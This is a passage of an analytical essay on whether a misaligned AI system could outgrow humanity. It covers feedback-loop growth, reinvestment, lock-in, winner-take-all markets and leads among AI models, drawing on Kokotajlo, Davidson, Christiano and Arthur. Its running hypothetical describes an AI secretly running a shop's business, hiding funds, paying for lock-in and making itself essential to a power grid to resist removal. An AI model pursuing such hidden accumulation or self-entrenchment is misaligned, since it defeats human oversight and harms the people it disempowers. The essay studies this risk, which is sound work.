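Ord argues that because loop strength can change, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range without making strong assumptions about how the process works. He would still count a measured strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the strength has been rising and how far the generation time could fall. A loop strength of 0.8 in the shop's accounts for the past year would be a reason to expect its growth to slow, but a weaker reason if the AI system were about to get access to the company's main bank account.

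## Growing faster than everyone else

Disempowerment depends on relative power, which is one actor's share of the total. If the wealth of the online shop's AI system grows by 20% a month while everyone else's grows by 25%, the system gets richer every month but its share shrinks.

Let s be the system's share of all power, g its growth rate, and r the growth rate of everyone else's power. The share then changes at the rate

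ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g − r)

A system's share, s, rises only if its growth rate, g, is higher than everyone else's, r, however high both are. If s is very small, it rises slowly at first, even when g is much higher than r.

### When everyone has the same loop

Suppose two actors start with 60 and 40 units of power, and both follow the earlier equation, dP/dt = kP^a. The loop strength, a, decides what happens to the leader's share:

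| Loop strength | Time | Leader's power | Follower's power | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (k = 1) | 20 | 315 | 266 | 54% |
| 1 (k = 0.1) | 20 | 443 | 296 | 60% |
| 2 (k = 0.001) | 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

With the weak loop, the smaller actor grows faster in percentage terms and catches up, whereas the strong loop makes the larger actor grow faster and pull away.

Biologists use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. They call the outcome "survival of everybody" when the loop strength is below 1, survival of the fittest when it is exactly 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1, according to *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013). Most of the artificial replicators that chemists have tested have a loop strength below 1, because finished copies interfere with further copying. Meszéna and Szathmáry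 trace the first observation of such growth to a 1986 experiment by von Kiedrowski.

Survival of the common puts a misaligned system that starts small at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI system has 0.1 units of power, humans have 99.9, and both have a loop strength of 2 with k = 0.001. Human power initially grows at a rate of 10% per unit of time and the AI system's at 0.01%. By time 9, the AI system's share has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%. To gain on humans from the start, the AI system would need a k about a thousand times larger than theirs, which means being about a thousand times better at turning a given amount of power into more.

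This obstacle is much smaller if growth accelerates only slightly. The AI system gains share if its k exceeds the human one by a factor of more than 999^(a − 1):

| Loop strength | How much larger the AI system's k must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any amount |
| 1.1 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 999 times |

At a loop strength of 0.5, the AI system would gain on humans even with the same k, and its share would reach about 21% by time 20. But this result depends on treating humanity as one large actor whose percentage growth slows as it gets bigger. If humanity were instead 999 independent firms with 0.1 units each, the AI system would grow at the same rate as each of them, and its share would stay at 0.1%. Its share would also stay at 0.1% at a loop strength of 2, although the firms would then grow much faster if they could combine. Claims about small actors catching up or falling behind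 therefore depend on who counts as one actor.

### A lasting difference in growth rates

A system that kept growing faster than everyone else could overcome almost any disadvantage in size. Suppose that a misaligned system starts with a millionth of all power and doubles its power every year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. If nothing saturates and nobody intervenes, its share changes as follows:

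| Years | Share of all power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 15 | 2% |
| 18 | 13% |
| 21 | 53% |

The system's share stays below 2% for about 15 of the 21 years, so a person watching only that share might not worry until late. But the system also has to multiply its power by about two million without running out of customers or machines, or having bad luck.

The example simply assumes the difference in growth rates, which rivals might remove by copying what the faster system does.

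### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to explain how one AI project could pull ahead even if progress were gradual and spread among many projects. He was responding to the objection that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo assumes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks Germany in 1939 would have beaten everyone in 1910. At that speed of progress, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years might give the same advantage. He says he is not a historian, and the comparison may understate how hard it is to occupy a world as well as defeat its armies.

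A project could get such a lead without out-innovating everyone else combined, because it could use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival had only the public discoveries and fewer secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

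In early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leading project gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

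If most discoveries are public, the leader's advantage, measured in time, shrinks. Suppose that public research gives two projects 900 ideas a year each, the leader finds another 100 in secret, and its rival finds 90. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, a gap its rival would need about 37 days to close. Then all research becomes ten times as fast. After a year, the leader is 200 ideas ahead, but its rival now gains 9,900 a year and could close the gap in about 7 days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a fast transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

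Even with the correction, a fixed lead in time may still be dangerous. In the 60 and 40 example with a loop strength of 2, the follower stays 8.3 units of time behind while the leader goes from 1.5 times the follower's power to 6 times. Kokotajlo's cars also get further apart in distance, which may be what matters in a war. When a commenter asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on ideas rather than time, he answered "Maybe". The correction does show that a project needs to produce much of its own progress to keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo still thought 30% of the strategically relevant research might be enough.

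### Could one country or company outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether economic growth alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. He imagines that AI can do both mental and physical work, so a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. He expects growth to accelerate as a result, although he notes that most economists don't.

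A modest lead could become enormous if growth accelerates. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

Trade makes this much harder. If the United States produced 25% of the world's output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output. To suggest that one country could get there, he notes that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and that a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States about 72%. This comparison is weak because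 a small share is much easier to multiply by eight than a large one. His observation that the United States and its allies together already produce about half of world output seems more useful.

A country that stopped trading would also lose access to goods it can't make, such as chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this loss if it were growing fast enough to recover within weeks or months.

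Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others, more seriously. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for much of the 20th century partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. Diffusion could be just as important with AI. Davidson says OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems to factories in countries such as Germany, which would build the new robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he is unsure whether it would make one.

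Kokotajlo replied in the comments that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If AI made a country progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would need months or years to take apart and copy its products, which would be obsolete by then. AI systems would also replace the human employees who might leak secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or possibly months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

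Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have advanced AI too, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed, provided their AI was about as good as the leader's, but he was imagining a leader whose AI was far better than anyone else's. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be very large during a rapid burst of AI progress. He expected the others to get similar AI once the burst ended, which might still leave them time to catch up in factories and robots. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how quickly the leader could build physical equipment before the others got similar AI.

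A misaligned system that starts by renting computers and selling programs is in a much worse position than the leading country that Kokotajlo and Davidson discuss. The system depends on other people's chips and electricity, and its suppliers also gain from the trade.

An appendix to Forethought's essay considers a single company, which is closer to the case of a misaligned system. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour. It would then have to acquire more physical equipment than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. Davidson supposes that the company has nine months to do this and starts with $1 trillion of equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its equipment doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion at the end.

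Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, so the monopoly would have to last almost nine years instead. He later added that equipment could double much faster if the company first used its AI for a burst of software progress, which made the scenario more plausible to him. He still considers it unlikely because governments would have strong reasons to intervene, and the company would need the cooperation of firms like ASML, which might demand a large share of the profits.

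If a leader did get far ahead by other means, it might be able to make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output could claim a similar share of the solar system before others caught up.

### Advantages that humans can copy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes the assumption that for any strategy a misaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain similar influence. If this is true, a system with 0.1% of all power should end up with roughly 0.1% of the influence over the future. An advantage would therefore help the system increase its share only to the extent that humans can't copy it or choose not to.

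In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano mentions that AI systems could think very quickly and be very numerous, which would make the world harder for humans to understand. Being able to copy themselves gives AI systems a large advantage over human workers. A firm might need months to recruit and train a programmer, but an AI system can start another copy of itself as soon as it has a computer to run it on. However, the firm can also copy its own AI, and if it has a thousand times as many computers as the misaligned system, it can run about a thousand times as many copies. Copying therefore favors whoever has the most computers, unless the misaligned system gets far more work out of each one.

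Speed is harder for humans to match if they want to stay in control. Suppose a misaligned system reinvests its earnings every 10 days and gains 5% each time. A firm uses equally good AI, but its managers take another 5 days to approve each investment. The misaligned system grows 5.9-fold in a year and the firm 3.3-fold, so the system would overtake a firm a thousand times its size in just under 12 years. The firm could remove the delay by letting its AI act without approval, but then it would be less able to notice if that AI was misaligned too. A misaligned system may also face delays, since moving money through shell companies takes time.

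Coordination could help a system keep its advantages to itself. Davidson worries that American companies would sell technology abroad even if this reduced America's share of world output, because each company would get the profit and the country would suffer most of the harm. He expects a single company to be better at refusing such sales. Copies of one AI system might be better still if they share the same goals, but it isn't obvious that they would. However, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* acknowledges that a project that hoards its innovations loses income and might fall behind rivals that sell theirs.

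Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, objects that humans might be unable to copy a strategy because it is too complex for them to understand. Aligned AI could understand it for them, but they would then have to let that AI make plans they couldn't check. This problem gets worse as AI improves, and having more money or computers doesn't solve it.

### Reinvesting everything

A misaligned system has no shareholders or family to support, so it could reinvest everything it earns. Economic theory gives some reason to think this would eventually matter a great deal. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes a model in which investors repeatedly divide their savings among assets that pay off in different circumstances. If one investor saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else, and is the only one who always judges the probabilities correctly,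 he eventually owns everything. He can do this without stealing, because the others spend a larger share of their wealth or lose money to him on mistaken bets.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, express the two advantages in a single number, the survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β measures patience, and in the simplest example it is also the fraction of wealth that an investor saves each period. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler distance), and is zero if they are exactly right. An investor's share approaches zero if their index is below the highest in the market. Attitudes to risk make no difference in this model.

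Patience can make up for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening each year. An investor who knows this and saves 95% of his wealth has an index of −0.051. A second investor who thinks the chance is 60% but saves 98% has a higher index, −0.041, so he eventually owns everything. If he thought the chance was 70%, his index would be −0.107 and he would eventually lose everything. A misaligned system that was more patient than humans and better at forecasting would have a higher index for both reasons.

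A system whose wealth grows faster than everyone else's can still take a long time to overtake them. Suppose a misaligned system has 0.1% of all wealth and spends nothing, while humans earn the same returns and spend 3% of their wealth each year. The system would take about 227 years to own half of all wealth, or about 66 years if humans spent 10% a year. Higher returns wouldn't shorten these times, because humans would earn them too.

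Some humans might also be willing to reinvest everything. Christiano argues that caring more about the long term may give misaligned AI only a "one-time advantage". Suppose an AI system has 0.1% of all wealth, equally patient humans have 9.9%, and the rest belongs to people who spend more. As the spenders' share falls to almost nothing, the AI system's share grows tenfold, to 1%, and then stops growing. Wei Dai isn't sure that the advantage would happen only once, and points out that even a single loss of this kind could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

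Reinvestment could also help a system survive bad luck. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner that firms maximizing the expected value of their dividends cap their reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. A system that pays no dividends could keep building up its reserves.

These conclusions are less secure outside the idealised markets for which economists proved them. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that markets reliably select for patience and accurate beliefs if they are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event, but may not if they are incomplete. For example, overly optimistic investors can push up the price of an asset, leading rational investors to spend more, save less and gradually disappear. A system that hides from its owners would have especially limited access to markets. The shop's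 AI system can't insure its secret account against discovery, so an accountant who finds the account could take everything in it, however patiently the system has saved.

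## Increasing returns and path dependence

In the equations so far, two actors that start with equal power and have equal loops stay equal forever. In practice, one of them might win an important customer by luck. Economists have studied when the effect of this kind of luck fades and when it permanently decides the outcome.

A technology has increasing returns if each further unit of adoption, scale or investment yields more than the last. A process is path-dependent if its long-run result depends on early events, which may be accidents. Lock-in is a state in which ordinary choices can no longer reverse an early lead. The economist Brian Arthur illustrates all three in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so eventually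 everyone drives on the same side, and no single driver gains by switching. Something as minor as a dog running into the road early might determine which side they end up on.

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Arthur turned this idea into a model, best known from his article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace their worn-out machines, and each makes a permanent choice. Half are "R-agents", who prefer A, and half are "S-agents", who prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

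Suppose that a preference is worth 2 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 2 + 0.1 for each adopter of A | 0.1 for each adopter of B |
| S-agent | 0.1 for each adopter of A | 2 + 0.1 for each adopter of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. If A gets 15 ahead, its popularity is worth an extra 1.5 units, but S-agents still choose B. Once A is more than 20 ahead, its popularity outweighs their preference, so they choose A too and A gains every new adopter from then on.

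One technology is certain to get more than 20 adopters ahead eventually, which takes 441 adopters on average. Each technology has a 50% chance of winning at the start, but if A gets 10 ahead, its chance rises to 74%. Even someone who knew everyone's tastes and every fact about the two technologies couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrived.

If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, the two technologies end up with nearly equal shares. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1 units, R-agents switch to B once A is more than 20 ahead, so neither technology can lead by more than 21. After 10,000 adopters, the shares are within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%, whatever happened early on.

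With increasing returns, the technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, technology A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and technology B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 units, but B would have been worth 38 if the same people had chosen it.

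Lock-in also gets more expensive to reverse as the lead grows. In the example with R-agents and S-agents, a subsidy of just over 0.1 units would persuade an S-agent to choose B when A is 21 ahead, but the subsidy would have to be more than 18 units when A is 200 ahead. Arthur therefore advises a government that clearly favours one technology to support it at the outset.

### Luck and lasting advantages

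Even with increasing returns, a small but lasting advantage can matter more than luck. If 55% of adopters prefer A instead of 50%, A wins 98.5% of the time. Luck matters more when returns are stronger, because lock-in comes sooner. If each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 adopters is enough for lock-in, and A wins only 73% of the time.

It can be hard to tell from history which of these happened. Arthur suggests that petrol cars might have beaten steam cars because of a temporary advantage between 1896 and 1898, when one or two better petrol designs appeared. The political scientist Scott Page disagrees in *Path Dependence* (2006), pointing out that farmers could carry petrol home in a can, while electricity was available mainly in cities and most Americans lived in the countryside. He thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history ran a million times.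 Page concludes that increasing returns aren't sufficient for path dependence, because one option's returns can be so much stronger than the others' that it wins whatever happens early on.

A misaligned AI system with a lasting advantage, such as faster decisions, would be more worrying than one that relied on luck, because the advantage would help it in every market it entered, while luck might help it only once.

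Increasing returns can also stop before either technology locks in. If the benefit of earlier adopters stops growing after the first 15, A's popularity never adds more than 1.5 units. S-agents then keep choosing B, and the two technologies share the market.

### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur's work describes four main sources of increasing returns: fixed costs, learning, coordination and expectations.

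A producer pays a fixed cost once, however much it sells. If a program costs $100,000 to write and $1 a copy to deliver, each copy costs $101 when the producer sells 1,000 but $2 when it sells 100,000. The Wilson Quarterly's *Diminished to Death* reports Arthur's view that high-technology goods are different largely because producers spend most of their money on research, so production costs don't rise with output.

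Learning improves a technology as people use it. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designers had experience with real flights. Coordination matters when people benefit from making the same choice, as railway companies do when they use the same track gauge as their neighbours. Expectations can strengthen these effects, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

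The AI system that secretly runs a business from the online shop could benefit from fixed costs and learning, because it can sell the same program many times and its copies can share what they learn. Its larger rivals can benefit in the same ways, and they have more customers to learn from. Coordination and expectations are harder for the system to use because they work best when customers know about a product and expect it to last, and the system is trying to hide.

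A popular AI product could benefit from all four without hiding, but the money would go to the company that sells it.

### When one side ends up with everything

Arthur's model shows that lock-in can happen, but mathematicians have found a more general condition with a model of balls and bins, also known as an urn model. Each bin is a product and each ball is a customer. Balls arrive one at a time, and the chance that a ball goes into a bin with *n* balls is proportional to *n*^*p*. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes three outcomes, shown here with the chance of the next ball when one bin has 60 balls and the other has 40:

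| *p* | Chance that the next ball goes to the leader | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a random value |
| 2 | 69% | One bin gets nearly everything |

The urn model adds chance, but its exponent *p* has the same role as loop strength, so the leader's share again tends to fall when *p* is below 1 and rise when it is above 1.

Suppose each bin starts with one ball. If *p* is 1, the first bin's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. If *p* is 2, one bin eventually gets every new ball, and there is an 88% chance that it's the bin that got the first new ball.

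"More than in proportion" isn't quite enough to guarantee this kind of monopoly. If the chance is proportional to some function *f*(*n*), *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that monopoly is certain if the sum

1/*f*(1) + 1/*f*(2) + 1/*f*(3) + ...

is finite, and impossible otherwise. To see why, imagine that each bin receives balls at random times, at a rate of *f*(*n*) per second. It waits 1/*f*(*n*) seconds for its next ball on average, so a finite sum means that it gets infinitely many balls in a finite time. The first bin to do this takes everything, much as power became infinite in a finite time when loop strength was above 1. If *f*(*n*) is *n* log *n*, it grows slightly faster than in proportion to *n*, but the sum is infinite and no bin gets a monopoly.

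Shares can also even out without the leader ever losing its lead. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* shows that one bin eventually takes a permanent lead without gaining a monopoly when *p* is above 0.5 but no higher than 1. When *p* is 0.8, for example, the leader might stay thousands of balls ahead while its share falls towards 50%.

Luck matters much less once both bins have many balls. With *p* at 2, a bin that starts with 4 balls against 6 has about a 12.5% chance of winning, but one that starts with 40 against 60 has less than a 0.1% chance. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proves more generally that a bin with more than half of a large number of balls will most likely keep its lead.

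Under this theory, a tiny actor is therefore unlikely to overtake a huge one by luck. A bin with 1 ball against another bin's 10 ends up ahead about once in a thousand attempts when *p* is 1, and less than once in a million when *p* is 2. A misaligned system with 0.1% of all power would be much further behind. Small events mostly determine which actor wins when the actors are already close, such as two AI companies with similar products.

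A small actor has a better chance in a new market, where nobody has many customers yet. But the model may exaggerate how completely the actor would win there. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that real monopolies are usually weaker than those in the model, and that there is often more than one very large competitor.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed when the typewriter market was new. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics more or less completed the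 layout.

QWERTY's early lead was tiny. Remington's typewriter cost $125 and sold badly, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. At the start of the 1880s, probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, some with a layout called "Ideal". Its middle row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY.

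David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which teachers developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each QWERTY machine or typist made the next more likely. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

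David argues that the industry settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented another layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which faster typing on that layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They examined the keyboard's history and records of typing experiments, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. A 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also gives David little support. It tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product, and Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Hossain and Morgan found no examples.

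Even if QWERTY is as good as its rivals, its success could still have depended on early accidents. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) uses probability theory and electronic searches to test several stories about the keyboard's origins, and finds strong support for David's and Arthur's view that it was path-dependent. The evidence for path dependence therefore seems better than the evidence that QWERTY made typists slower.

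In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early events affect the result but do no harm, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second, people regret the result and would find it hard to change, but they chose sensibly given what they knew. In the third, they could have known about and obtained a better option, but ended up with a worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a serious challenge to the view that markets produce good outcomes.

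Second-degree path dependence is enough to cause concern about AI risk. A hospital network might choose an AI system that passes every available test, reorganise its work around it, and discover ten years later that the system is misaligned. Nobody would have made an avoidable mistake, but the hospitals might be unable to treat patients without the system. Doubts that markets make avoidable mistakes are therefore only slightly reassuring.

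Page, by contrast, argues that QWERTY became locked in mainly because each sale hurt other keyboards, since someone who owned one typewriter had little use for another. If each sale had made QWERTY more valuable without hurting its rivals, people could eventually have bought both. Similarly, an AI system that gets richer locks humans out only if it takes something they need, such as customers, chips or political support, or makes it harder for them to use what they have.

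### Technologies with aims of their own

The technologies Arthur describes have no aims. He assumes that anyone can use them and that nobody manipulates the competition, and he leaves open what would happen if someone did. A misaligned system would have a reason to plan for lock-in instead of relying on chance.

Planning could be very effective. In the example with R-agents and S-agents, suppose that the system benefits from technology A and pays each S-agent just enough to choose it. Each payment is just over 2 units at first and falls by 0.1 for each adopter by which A leads. Every agent then chooses A, which locks in after 21 adoptions. About half of these agents would have chosen A anyway, so the payments total only about 10.5 units on average. Without them, A would have a 50% chance of winning.

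Opponents could pay people to choose B, but would need to start early. When A is 10 ahead, the system must pay an S-agent just over 1 unit to choose A, while its opponents must pay an R-agent just over 3 to choose B. Money and foresight would then matter more than chance. Humans have far more money, but they might see only a popular product and not realize they should oppose it.

People also have ways to escape lock-in that don't appear in Arthur's model. For example, no single driver could change which side of the road everyone uses, but Sweden's government moved traffic from the left to the right in one night in 1967. The online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describe lock-in as occurring when switching costs more than the new technology is worth. By that standard, a slightly slower keyboard could last for a very long time, but people who discovered that an AI system was trying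 to disempower them would accept enormous losses to get rid of it.

Unlike a keyboard layout, a misaligned AI system could deliberately make itself harder to remove, for example by becoming essential to a power grid. It could also try to prevent people from learning that they had a reason to switch.

The system's growth might also provoke opposition. Page describes a "Balancing Process" in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and adds one of the opposite colour, so a colour that gets ahead becomes less likely to gain the next ball. The shares always return to 50%, whatever happened early on. He compares this to politics, where one group's success can lead its opponents to organise. If customers like the shop system's programs and suspect nothing, each sale may make the next one easier. But if an engineer finds a hidden copy of the system in one of the programs and warns everyone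 else, then the more customers the system has won, the more people will be searching for it.

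## Winner-take-all markets and how long leads last

An actor can win almost all of a market without any lock-in. In some markets, a slightly better product takes nearly all the customers, but they leave as soon as something better appears, so a large lead doesn't necessarily last.

### Large rewards for small differences

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as good. One reason is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. The other is that a performer can sometimes reach a larger audience with little extra effort.

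Suppose 1,000 singers each fill a local hall with 500 people who pay $20. Each singer earns $10,000 a night, and the best can't earn much more because her hall is full. If she can sell recordings, all 500,000 listeners can buy hers at the same price. If they all do, she earns $10 million, and a singer who is 1% worse earns nothing.

The economist Robert H. Frank, who wrote *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) with Philip Cook, explains in a similar way why a small difference in talent can justify a huge difference in executive pay. If a company earns $10 billion a year and one candidate for chief executive would earn it 3% more than the other, hiring the better one is worth $300 million.

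A finished program, like a recording, can be copied for each new customer, but an AI system that does new work for each customer needs computers to serve each one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When the best system has no computers to spare, the remaining customers have to use the second best.

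Network effects, a source of the increasing returns in Arthur's model, can also make a small lead grow. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Suppose a messaging app is worth 10 cents a month to someone for each friend who uses it. An app with 60 of their friends is worth $6, and one with 40 is worth $4, so new users tend to choose the larger app, which makes it larger still. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, who developed much of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, call this "tipping". They note that differences in taste can let several networks coexist, and that compatibility can remove the leader's advantage. If users of the two apps can message one another, each app is worth $10. Firms with large networks therefore tend to resist compatibility.

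AI models probably have weaker network effects than messaging apps. A programmer gains little when strangers use the same model, and can often send the next request to a different one.

There is some evidence that the largest companies have been taking a larger share of sales. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues studied American industries between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to 30% in the average retail industry, and from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing. They suggest that the most productive firms gained customers as technology and global competition made it easier for buyers to choose the best. But these figures count the four largest firms in each year, which may not be the same four.

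Superstar effects reward whoever is best now, but they become part of a feedback loop only if the winner can use the reward to stay the best.

### Inequality without an advantage from size

Firms can become very unequal in size even if large ones have no advantage in percentage growth. The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, an idea now called Gibrat's law.

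Suppose many firms start with $1 million each. Every year, each firm has an equal chance of growing by 25% or shrinking by 20%, however large it has become. After 50 years, a firm with 34 good years has about $55 million, and a firm with 16 has about $18,000. The largest 1% of firms hold about 22% of all the money, while the smaller half hold about 6%.

This is a loop strength of 1 plus luck, so a firm's size gives no reason to expect its share to rise. Someone who saw only the final sizes might wrongly conclude that the winners' growth had accelerated.

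To tell the difference, we need to compare the growth rates of large and small firms. In a 1987 paper on publicly traded American manufacturers, the economist Bronwyn Hall found that Gibrat's law described the larger firms well, and that the smaller ones grew somewhat faster than it predicts. This suggests that the typical company's loop strength is about 1 or slightly lower. A particular industry could still have a stronger loop, but the existence of giant companies is weak evidence for one.

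A misaligned AI system could also get rich by luck, but it probably wouldn't get very far that way. In the example, fewer than 1% of firms grow more than fiftyfold in 50 years, while the system running the online shop would have to grow its money a millionfold to go from $1,000 to $1 billion.

### How leaders lose

Most of the largest companies eventually lose that position. The economic historian Leslie Hannah followed the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912. By 1995, about half had disappeared as independent companies, and only about a fifth were still among the 100 largest.

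Standard Oil lost its dominance through both new competition and regulation. At its peak in the late 19th century, it refined about 90% of American oil. Its share fell to about two-thirds after new oil fields opened in Texas and elsewhere, where rivals such as Gulf and Texaco could grow. In 1911, the Supreme Court ended the company's control of the market by ordering it to split into 34 parts. But its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his shares in the new companies and became even richer as their prices rose.

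Nokia lost its lead in smartphones to a new technology, partly because of problems inside the company. Its share of worldwide smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about 3% in 2013, after Apple and Google had introduced better software. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed Nokia's managers and engineers for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016). They found that middle managers were afraid to tell their superiors how far behind Nokia's own software was, so senior managers made plans that the company couldn't carry out.

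A misaligned AI system might avoid some of these problems. Its copies wouldn't fear for their careers, so they might report bad news more honestly, at least if they shared the same goals. New technology would threaten it less if it could do the research itself. But a successful system would still face competition from newer AI systems, which might be better.

The more important difference is what the leader can do to its rivals. Nokia couldn't lawfully shut down Apple's factories, so it could only use its lead to try to make better phones. A system willing to break the law might need only a temporary lead, provided the lead was large enough and the system could use it to stop anyone from replacing it.

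### Leads among AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the top position in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, at 98 days.

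This count makes it look as if no company can stay ahead, because it includes the times a company overtook itself. Scores and release dates published by Epoch AI show that OpenAI's models led for about 90% of the time between September 2024 and early June 2026. Google's models took the lead three times, for two to three weeks each. OpenAI repeatedly replaced its own leading model before a rival overtook it.

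OpenAI led for a long time, but by a small margin. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top position in June 2026, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 against 160 for OpenAI's best model. The uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score was several times this difference. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead represents less than a month of progress.

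OpenAI stayed at the top of the index for a long time without opening a wide gap, at least among released models. This suggests that leading doesn't make it much easier to pull further ahead. However, the index can't measure how far ahead a company's unreleased models are, and those would matter most if the company used them to speed up its own research.

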